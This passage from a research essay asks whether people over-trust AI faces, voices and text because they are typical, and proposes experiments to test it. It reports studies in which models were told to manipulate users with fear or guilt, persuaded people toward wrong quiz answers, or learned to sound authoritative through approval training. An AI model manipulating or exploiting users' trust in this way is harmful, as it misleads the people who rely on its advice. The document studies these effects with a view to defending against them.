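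Suppose a fraudster contacts 100,000 people and deceives one in 10,000, which makes 10 victims. If AI lets the fraudster contact a million people for the same money, there will be 100 victims, even though each person is no more trusting than before. If AI instead made each of the original 100,000 people 10% more likely to be deceived, there would be 11 victims. Police would record a rise in AI fraud in both cases. With numbers like these, a modest effect of trust would be hard to detect alongside a large effect of scale.

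Separating the two would require knowing how often the same approach succeeds with and without AI material. Complaints don't contain that information, because they come only from people who were targeted, and usually deceived. They are still useful for deciding how much effort to put into preventing AI fraud, since a victim's loss is the same whatever made the fraud possible.

### What counts as manipulation

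Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main proposals. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The secrecy matters because people can't consent to influence they are unaware of, and may fail to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

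Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting it, so they look for incentives and intent in the system itself. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. One possible test of intent is whether the system would behave differently if its behaviour no longer had that effect. An incentive does not guarantee intent, because a system may never learn to act on it.

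People's intent can also be a matter of degree. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulators need not realise they are manipulating anyone, as long as they are pursuing some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

Other accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. This is close to the working definition given at the start, but it may be too broad. Graphic pictures of smoking damage can put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new, yet few would call the pictures manipulative. Carroll and colleagues mention a related definition, by Kenton and others, that might count a story as harmful manipulation merely because it plays on the emotions.

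The differences between these accounts are clearer in particular cases. In the first, a fraudster picks the most trusted of many generated faces for a fake financial adviser. In the second, a bank tests synthetic voices on its customers and keeps the one they approve of most. In the third, people trust a model's faces or voices more than human ones, although nobody wanted them to.

| Account | Fraudster's chosen face | Bank's tuned voice | Unsought default |
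|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Only if the bank secretly aims at a weakness | Not manipulation, since nobody intends it |
| Intent or incentive | Manipulation, through the fraudster's intent | Incentive likely, intent doubtful | Neither, unless training rewarded trust |
| Bypassing reason | Manipulation | Depends on how the voice affects decisions | Possibly manipulation |

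Under all the accounts, the fraudster is wrong to lie about who is speaking and to use the face to make the lie believable. The image generator needs no intent, because the fraudster intends the deception.

The bank is harder to judge because customers may like a voice for good or bad reasons. A clear voice helps them think, but one they like because it makes them feel safe may lead them to sign a loan agreement without reading it. As long as voices that make people feel safe score higher, the selection process will tend to favor them, even if the bank only wanted satisfied customers. Any intent must lie with the bank or the selection process, since the finished voice does not plan anything.

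The bank's knowledge and its use of the voice also matter. A bank that has noticed that customers buy more unsuitable loans when they hear the new voice, and keeps using it, is at least reckless in Baron's sense. If the bank uses the voice only to read out account balances, customers are making hardly any decision that it could distort.

Developers did not train StyleGAN2 to win trust, and people do not use truncation for that purpose. So on accounts of manipulation that require intent or an incentive, StyleGAN2 manipulates nobody, even if people trust its faces too readily. Chatbots are different, because developers train them on human approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots may sound authoritative when they are wrong because authoritative language fooled the people who rated their answers. A chatbot trained this way is more like the bank's voice, even if its developers never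 wanted it to win undeserved trust.

Only the bypassing-reason account could treat StyleGAN2's default as manipulation, since people who trust a face because it is average are not responding to a reason. But then anyone born with a trustworthy-looking face would manipulate everyone they met. Carroll and colleagues have a similar worry about definitions that leave out intent. They think a definition is too lax if it covers a system that does something covert and harmful only because it was trying out actions during training.

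It seems better to treat a trusted default that nobody sought as a hazard. It can hurt people, and whoever maintains the system should fix it, but it doesn't manipulate them. That can change once a company exploits the effect knowingly. Since 2022, developers have been able to read that people trust StyleGAN2's faces slightly more than real ones. A company that now chooses such faces for its invented sales agents because they sell more is using the face much as the fraudster does, though it may be honest about everything else.

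### The good-design objection

One might object that a company using a pleasant synthetic voice is doing nothing new and is no more manipulative than a broadcaster. Broadcasters hire announcers with pleasant voices and train them to speak clearly and warmly, and nobody calls that manipulation. In one of the voice studies, people who were trying to sound trustworthy scored about as well as synthetic voices. Carroll and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, which is that almost any AI system that deals with people influences them, and some, such as a program that chooses mathematics exercises for students, would be useless if they did not.

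The scale of AI is a common objection and a good reason to study the effect, and perhaps to regulate it, because an effect too small to matter in one conversation may matter in a hundred million. But scale doesn't turn good design into manipulation, since a television announcer also reaches millions. It makes a clearer difference to oversight. Anyone can listen to what an announcer says on air, but a company whose system speaks differently to each customer may be unable to check what the system has said. Carroll and colleagues report a similar concern about personalised advertising, where companies may produce more versions than they can monitor or recover.

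The objection is weaker where the pleasant appearance suggests something false. A portrait on an adviser's profile implies that the person shown exists and will answer for the advice, so it misleads if there is no such person, however ordinary the face. A cloned voice likewise implies that a particular person is speaking, but a bank's synthetic voice does not if the bank says it is synthetic. Its warmth may suggest goodwill that no machine feels, but an announcer reading an advertisement may not feel any either.

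AI may have made some once-informative cues unreliable, as in the "fluency trap" that Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe for polished prose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all financial advisers are competent, and that 90% of the competent ones but only 20% of the others can write a polished letter without AI. The writer of a polished letter would then be competent 82% of the time (0.9/(0.9 + 0.2)). If AI lets 95% of both groups write one, that figure falls to 50%. Clients who still judge advisers by their prose will trust too many of them, even if nobody sets out to exploit the habit.

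The same has happened to familiar voices, which Seth calls one of our simplest signals of identity. Ten years ago, a man who recognised an acquaintance's voice on the telephone was almost certainly right. If he sends money on that basis alone today, he is making a mistake, even though his reasoning hasn't changed.

This reply explains why a synthetic voice or text can mislead when an announcer's voice does not. An announcer's voice never proved that the product was good, so the public loses nothing when a machine does the reading instead. But the reply shows only that people's habits of trust have become unreliable. To call someone a manipulator, we would still have to show that they knowingly or recklessly relied on those habits. The reply may also become weaker over time, as people learn that polish no longer proves much.

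### The EU AI Act

European law sets a different test for manipulation from any of these accounts. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

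The word "effect" means that a company can break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. A harmful effect counts only if the system uses one of the listed techniques, and the manipulative ones must be "purposeful". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discussed a draft of the Act, argued that being purposeful need not require a system to plan as a person does. Requiring intent would separate systematic manipulation aimed at some outcome from behaviour that is manipulative only by chance.

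According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for instance through training on human feedback. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy.

A fraudster who uses an AI face to sell worthless investments would probably meet all the conditions, though ordinary fraud law already covers this. The bank might meet them if its voice led many customers into ruinous loans and the selection process had favoured it for that reason. A default that nobody sought almost certainly would not. StyleGAN2's faces are systematically more average than real ones, but they were not made that way to win trust. An extra third of a point on a seven-point trust scale is also far from significant harm. A lawyer might argue that averageness works subliminally because viewers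 don't notice its influence, but they can plainly see the face itself.

Article 50 of the Act addresses transparency rather than manipulation. It covers synthetic content, deepfakes and systems that interact with people, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a form that software can read. Those who publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that the content is artificial.

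These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Generative systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Cobalt. The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 in July, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

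The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice clearly qualifies, but a portrait of someone who does not exist may not. The provider must still mark the image file, but ordinary viewers won't see the mark unless a website or app displays it, and fraudsters are unlikely to label anything themselves.

A label may not change much even when people see it. In the British experiment with a persuasive chatbot, a prominent AI label made no detectable difference, while showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect on their opinions. Article 50 requires disclosure that a system is AI, but not disclosure of its instructions. So the bank would have to tell callers that its voice is artificial, but not that it chose the voice because customers approved of it.

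## How the hypothesis could be tested

The missing experiment would vary how typical an AI model's output is, keep everything else the same and measure whether people rely more on the more typical output. The tools for it already exist. Participants could answer two-choice questions for money, receive advice presented by an AI-generated face, voice or text, and then have a chance to change their answers. For each question, the researchers would randomly choose a more typical or less typical output from the same model and, separately, right or wrong advice. If the hypothesis is correct, people should follow the advice more often when the output is more typical, even when the advice is wrong.

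The same task works for faces, voices and text. In the face version, everyone reads the same words beside different portraits. In the voice version, everyone hears the same words in different voices. In the text version, only the wording changes. The hard part is changing typicality without changing anything else that affects trust.

### Faces

Truncation, which pulls StyleGAN2's codes towards their mean, is the simplest way to control how average the faces are. The researchers would draw several hundred sets of random numbers and make two portraits from each, one without truncation (s = 1) and one with a moderate amount (say s = 0.7). They would then check that the truncated faces are more average, using Ivory and Nightingale's landmark distances and asking separate raters how much each face would stand out in a crowd. *Rarity Score* (2022) provides a measure of how uncommon each generated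 image is, which they could use as another check. It also reports that faces made with s at 0.2 or below are almost identical to the one made from the mean code, so participants would soon notice the repetition.

Truncation also makes faces look more real. In *HYPE* (2019), people had to see truncated StyleGAN faces for 363 milliseconds before they could tell that the images were fake, compared with 241 milliseconds for untruncated ones. People might therefore trust truncated faces more because those faces have fewer flaws. Software can score image quality, as in *On the Applicability of Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2021), which compared 50,000 faces at each of three levels of truncation. To learn how much quality alone affects trust, researchers could use only pairs of equal quality and add a group of slightly blurred portraits.

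*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) found that stronger truncation also made StyleGAN2's faces less racially diverse. When the model was trained on its usual, mostly White data, a classifier labelled more of them White. It would be better to pull each face towards the mean code for people of the same sex, race and approximate age. Expression also needs to be controlled, because truncation could make a solemn face smile if the mean face smiles. Averaging each face with its mirror image, as Li and Liu did, would remove differences in symmetry.

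A further set of portraits could show whether it matters that truncated faces are alike, apart from being average. Let a be the code of one distinctive face, about as far from the mean code m as most codes are. The researchers could make faces from

w' = m + 0.7(w − m) + 0.71(a − m)

These faces vary as little as those with s = 0.7, because the last term is the same for all of them. But they are about as far from the mean as untruncated faces, since 0.7² + 0.71² ≈ 1 and codes with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles to each other. If people trust faces for being typical, they should trust these no more than untruncated ones.

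Guidance is a poorer way to control averageness in diffusion models, because raising it doesn't simply make faces more average. Researchers could instead keep guidance fixed, generate thousands of faces and use landmark distances to pick pairs that differ in averageness but match in expression and quality.

Researchers could also test memory, because face-space theory predicts that people confuse typical faces more easily than distinctive ones. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, people recognised AI faces better than human ones, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts if AI faces are more typical. But those participants could tell AI faces from human ones better than chance, and the features that let them do so may also have made the AI faces memorable. Comparing truncated and untruncated faces from one generator would reduce that problem.

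### Voices

Some speech generators take a voiceprint and produce speech in the corresponding voice. Researchers could move a voiceprint v towards the mean m for speakers of the same sex, using v' = m + s(v − m) with s between 0 and 1, and have the generator produce the same sentence with each version. They would also need to measure the voiceprint of each recording, since the generator may not reproduce the one it was given.

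A voice nearer the mean may also be clearer, faster or closer to a favoured accent. The researchers should match the recordings for length, loudness and harmonics-to-noise ratio, and ask other listeners to write down what they hear through background noise. Small technical differences can affect credibility. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), people rated the message in a synthetic video 6.22 for credibility when the speech was less clear, 5.87 when the picture was less clear, and 5.81 when the sound and picture were out of sync. The first two ratings differ by about a third of a standard deviation, which is more than typicality is likely to contribute.

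Making a voice more average also tends to make it more like any given listener's voice, and Jaggy and colleagues found that resemblance to the listener affected trust more than typicality did. So the researchers should record each participant's voice beforehand and choose pairs of synthetic voices that differ in typicality but resemble that participant's voice equally.

### Text

For text, the cleanest method is to have a model write about a hundred versions of the same advice, all making the same fixed list of claims. A base model from a different family then scores each version by the average probability of its words, and the researchers use a high-scoring and a low-scoring version in the experiment. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "It was in 1932 that the bridge opened" make the same claim, but a language model will probably find the first more predictable.

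Language models often change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its expressed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. Always picking the most probable next word made the problem worse. An experiment that only compared more and less probable text could therefore end up comparing confident advice with cautious advice.

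Belem and colleagues also provide a way to check which version sounds more certain. They had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two versions, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. Its answers correlated with the average human judgment at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. Since people agreed only weakly with one another, it would be sensible to have several people check the final pairs as well.

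*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) notes that repetitive text can score as highly predictable while being hard to read, and that punctuation and length also affect probability scores. The two versions should be about equally long and equally grammatical, and readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment should find the same claims in both. Researchers should measure reading time rather than make the versions equally easy to read. On the fluency account, people trust typical text more because it is easier to read, so equalising ease of reading would remove the effect the researchers are looking for.

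The alternative is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. This is closer to what users experience, but post-training also changes length, layout, flattery and accuracy. The comparison would therefore show how much post-training as a whole affects trust, but not whether typicality causes the effect. Researchers could at least use Olmo 3's intermediate versions to separate the effect of imitation from that of preference training.

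### Trust, reliance and excess trust

The experiment needs to measure three outcomes. The first is the usual trust rating. The second is reliance, measured by whether people change their answers when money depends on being right. The third is excess trust, which is how much more often people follow wrong advice from the AI than from a matched human source.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain why people should answer once before they see the advice. If someone's final answer agrees with wrong advice, they may have relied on it or made the same mistake independently, and their first answer shows which happened. Twenty of the studies used this method in at least one experiment. Committing to an answer first may make people more careful than they are in ordinary life, so one group should receive the advice straight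 away.

Reliance has to be measured for right and wrong advice separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, do this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the rate at which people follow right advice and F the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

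where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. The criterion c measures their general willingness to follow advice, and is negative when they are lenient. The numbers in this table are invented, and its last column assumes that half the advice is right.

| Adviser | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | d′ | c | Final answers correct |
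|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| AI, less careful users | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 58.5% |
| AI, more discerning users | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% |

Both groups of AI users follow right advice more often than people with a human adviser do, so an experiment with only right advice would make the groups look the same. But the less careful users have only become more willing to agree, and their excess trust is 23 percentage points, compared with −20 for the more discerning users. Typical wording could conceivably make people either more willing to agree or more discerning, because text that is easier to follow might also make errors easier to spot. The claim that people trust AI material too readily predicts a lower c (more willingness to agree) without a higher d′ (better ability to tell right advice from wrong).

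A lenient criterion isn't always a mistake. If 90% of the advice were right, the less careful users would answer correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 60% for people with the human adviser. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. It also addresses the problem that z is infinite when someone follows all or none of the advice. The usual remedy is to add half to the number of times they followed it and one to the number of chances. Someone who followed right advice five times out of five then has a rate of 5.5/6, or about 92%.

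These measures can be applied to existing data. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and paired them with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Excess trust, measured on the wrong answers, was therefore about 10 points.

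Those averages imply a d′ of 1.31 and a c of −0.55 for Claude, and a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.33 for the humans. Claude seems to have made people more willing to agree without making them better at judging when they should. The calculation is rough, because it combines people with different habits and includes those who would have given the persuader's answer anyway.

People can also trust AI too little. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with someone, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, which implies a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. They switched too rarely, given that the AI was right in 77% of all cases. Most of the advice was a prediction without a fluent argument or a face, so excess trust may depend heavily on how an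 AI presents its advice.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Flattering training data, optimisation for approval and selection of outputs could each raise trust even if typicality had no effect. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is correct.

| Change to the experiment | Typicality | Flattering data | Approval optimisation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make outputs more typical | Trust rises | No change | No change | No change |
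| Use human material from the model's own training source | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Add preference training, with typicality held constant | No change | No change | Trust rises | No change |
| Use random outputs instead of chosen ones | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |

Several explanations may be partly true, so the researchers should measure the size of each change and decide in advance how small a change they will treat as no change.

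The most informative test would compare typicality and approval as explanations for trust. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) describes a method for editing a portrait so that the person looks more trustworthy. Researchers could use it to make some faces both more appealing and less average. If trust depends on typicality, people should trust these faces less than the originals, but if it depends on approval, they should trust them more. The equivalent for text is an answer that gets a high score from a reward model but a low probability from a base model.

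The effect of selecting which outputs to show people is easy to test but easy to overlook. *Capturing variability in children's faces* describes a set of about 500 faces chosen from 50,000 generated with StyleGAN2. Most of the rejected faces were dropped because they did not look like children or because the set already had enough faces of that race, but some were dropped for distorted features. An experiment on trust by default should compare a random sample of everything the model produced, including the failures, with a hand-picked sample.

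### Random assignment and mediation analysis

An easier approach would be to ask people how typical each AI and human item seems, then use a statistical method called mediation analysis to test whether those ratings account for the difference in trust. Liu, Salvi and colleagues similarly analysed their persuaders' language, and suggest that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. They may be right, but a persuader who knows more will usually both sound surer and argue better, and it is hard to tell from the analysis which of these persuaded people.

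Mediation analysis can find effects that don't exist. Suppose AI faces are rated half a point more typical than human ones, but typicality has no effect on trust and people trust both kinds of face equally. Suppose also that some viewers find a particular face agreeable for reasons of their own, which raises their ratings of its typicality and its trustworthiness by the same amount. If this accounts for half the variation in typicality ratings within each kind of face, the analysis will estimate that each point of typicality adds 0.5 points of trust. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that typicality gives AI faces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points of extra trust, and that something else takes 0.25 points away.

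Random assignment avoids this because viewers' private reactions can't determine which version they see. But truncation and rewriting change more than typicality, and random assignment doesn't remove those side effects. The researchers have to rely on the checks and extra groups already described to account for them.

### How many people, how many items and which humans

Suppose the researchers want to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power, meaning that they would find it four times out of five if it existed. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs

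n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/0.2² ≈ 390 people

This assumes that the only chance variation is between people. In fact, one face or voice may be unusually likeable, and adding more viewers does not average that out. If 10% of the variation in trust lies between items, each person judges one item, and each group sees k different items, the requirement becomes

0.1/k + 0.9/n ≤ 0.00255

With ten items per group, the first term alone is 0.01, so no number of participants would be enough. Each group needs about 580 people with 100 items, or about 440 with 200. Making both versions of a face from the same random numbers helps a lot, because much of what is likeable about the face is then the same in both groups.

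Testing for excess trust may require a larger sample. If each person received one piece of wrong advice, detecting a gap as large as the one between Claude and its human rivals would take about 350 people per group. Detecting a gap between 40% and 43% would take about 4,200 per group. Giving each person several wrong answers would reduce the number of people needed, but too many would make them suspicious of every answer.

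The human baseline should differ from the AI only in what the experiment is testing. To test for excess trust in a generated voice, researchers should compare it with a person reading the same advice at the same pace, recorded at the same audio quality. For text, the human writer should have the same facts, as much time as they want and a bonus for persuading people. The experiment should ideally include both ordinary participants and trained professionals. Participants shouldn't know which sources are human, except in groups where the researchers deliberately vary that knowledge.

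### Remedies as further groups

The same experiment could test ways to reduce excess trust. Labels are the obvious candidate, since European law now requires some of them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies. The message was labelled as written by an expert AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The AI label was believed by 94.6% of those who saw it.

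The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label might have removed up to about a sixth of the messages' effect. The label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were. Support may have been slightly lower with the AI label than with the human label (by 1.04 points, with an interval from 2.89 points lower to 0.80 points higher), and older people reacted against the AI label more. The study tested only four messages, but its result agrees with that of the British chatbot experiment.

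Labels can lower trust in AI without lowering its influence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite research by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings about AI's fallibility reduced people's trust in the system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles, and an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts with AI-generated images. The effect of a label probably depends on whether people have anything besides the source to judge by. A test of labels should therefore include wrong advice and report both d′, which measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, and c, which measures their overall tendency to accept or reject it. A label that makes people reject right and wrong advice equally may reduce excess trust and still leave them with worse answers.

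Showing readers evidence could work better. In a study by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had support, and readers rated true summaries 8.08 out of 10 and false ones 3.93. However, the researchers had set the panel to be right every time. When they tried their automatic scoring method on 200 real AI answers, it ranked a false answer as more doubtful than a true one only 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. People could also trust a panel too readily even if it is often wrong.

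Wider sampling addresses typicality directly. The researchers could use Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers at once, or train the model further on human answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves a limit on how far such a model can differ from people in variety. If C is the probability that two answers to the same prompt agree, then

|C(human) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(human‖model)

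If the divergence between the model's answers and people's is 0.01 and two people agree 30% of the time, two answers from the model must agree between 20% and 40% of the time. If typicality causes excess trust, wider sampling should reduce the excess. If trust falls only because the answers have become worse, that should be visible in d′ and in readers' ratings of quality.

Feedback on accuracy has the best evidence so far. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants became much warier of a misleading adviser once they learned the correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues also found that their AI persuaders became less effective as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. Outside a laboratory, though, people often learn too late, or never, that advice was wrong.

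Berger and colleagues propose not showing people the AI's advice, so that no face, voice or wording can lead them to trust it too readily. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. Across the ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. But it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong.

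### Existing studies and developers' tests

The quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues comes closest to the proposed experiment. It used real money, right and wrong advice assigned at random, and human persuaders with an incentive to persuade. But it did not vary how typical Claude's messages were, and Claude may have known more than the human persuaders. Its 10-point gap therefore measures excess trust in one AI system but does not show the cause. Researchers could vary typicality by rewriting each of Claude's messages, before the quiz taker saw it, into a more or less probable version with the same claims.

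AI developers have begun to run their own tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side, and others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by giving up part of their bonus to support a campaign or by investing it.

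One version of Gemini had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other had instructions not to deceive. In the policy studies, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour about equally. On investments, both influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. On health, the second version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Counting manipulative tactics therefore predicts influence poorly, and it would miss trust by default altogether, because a typical face or a smooth sentence is not a tactic.

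These studies had no human persuader, so they can't show whether people trust the AI more than they would trust a person. They also had no correct answers, so we can't tell which participants relied on bad advice. They used only text and did not vary typicality. Their scale is still a good model, particularly the use of three countries. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and what counts as a typical face or accent must also differ between those countries.

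A single test of this kind won't be enough to rank AI models. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that manipulated most in one task did not reliably manipulate most in another. The same may be true of trust by default, so a developer who found no excess trust in a model's investment advice would still have to test its voice over the phone.
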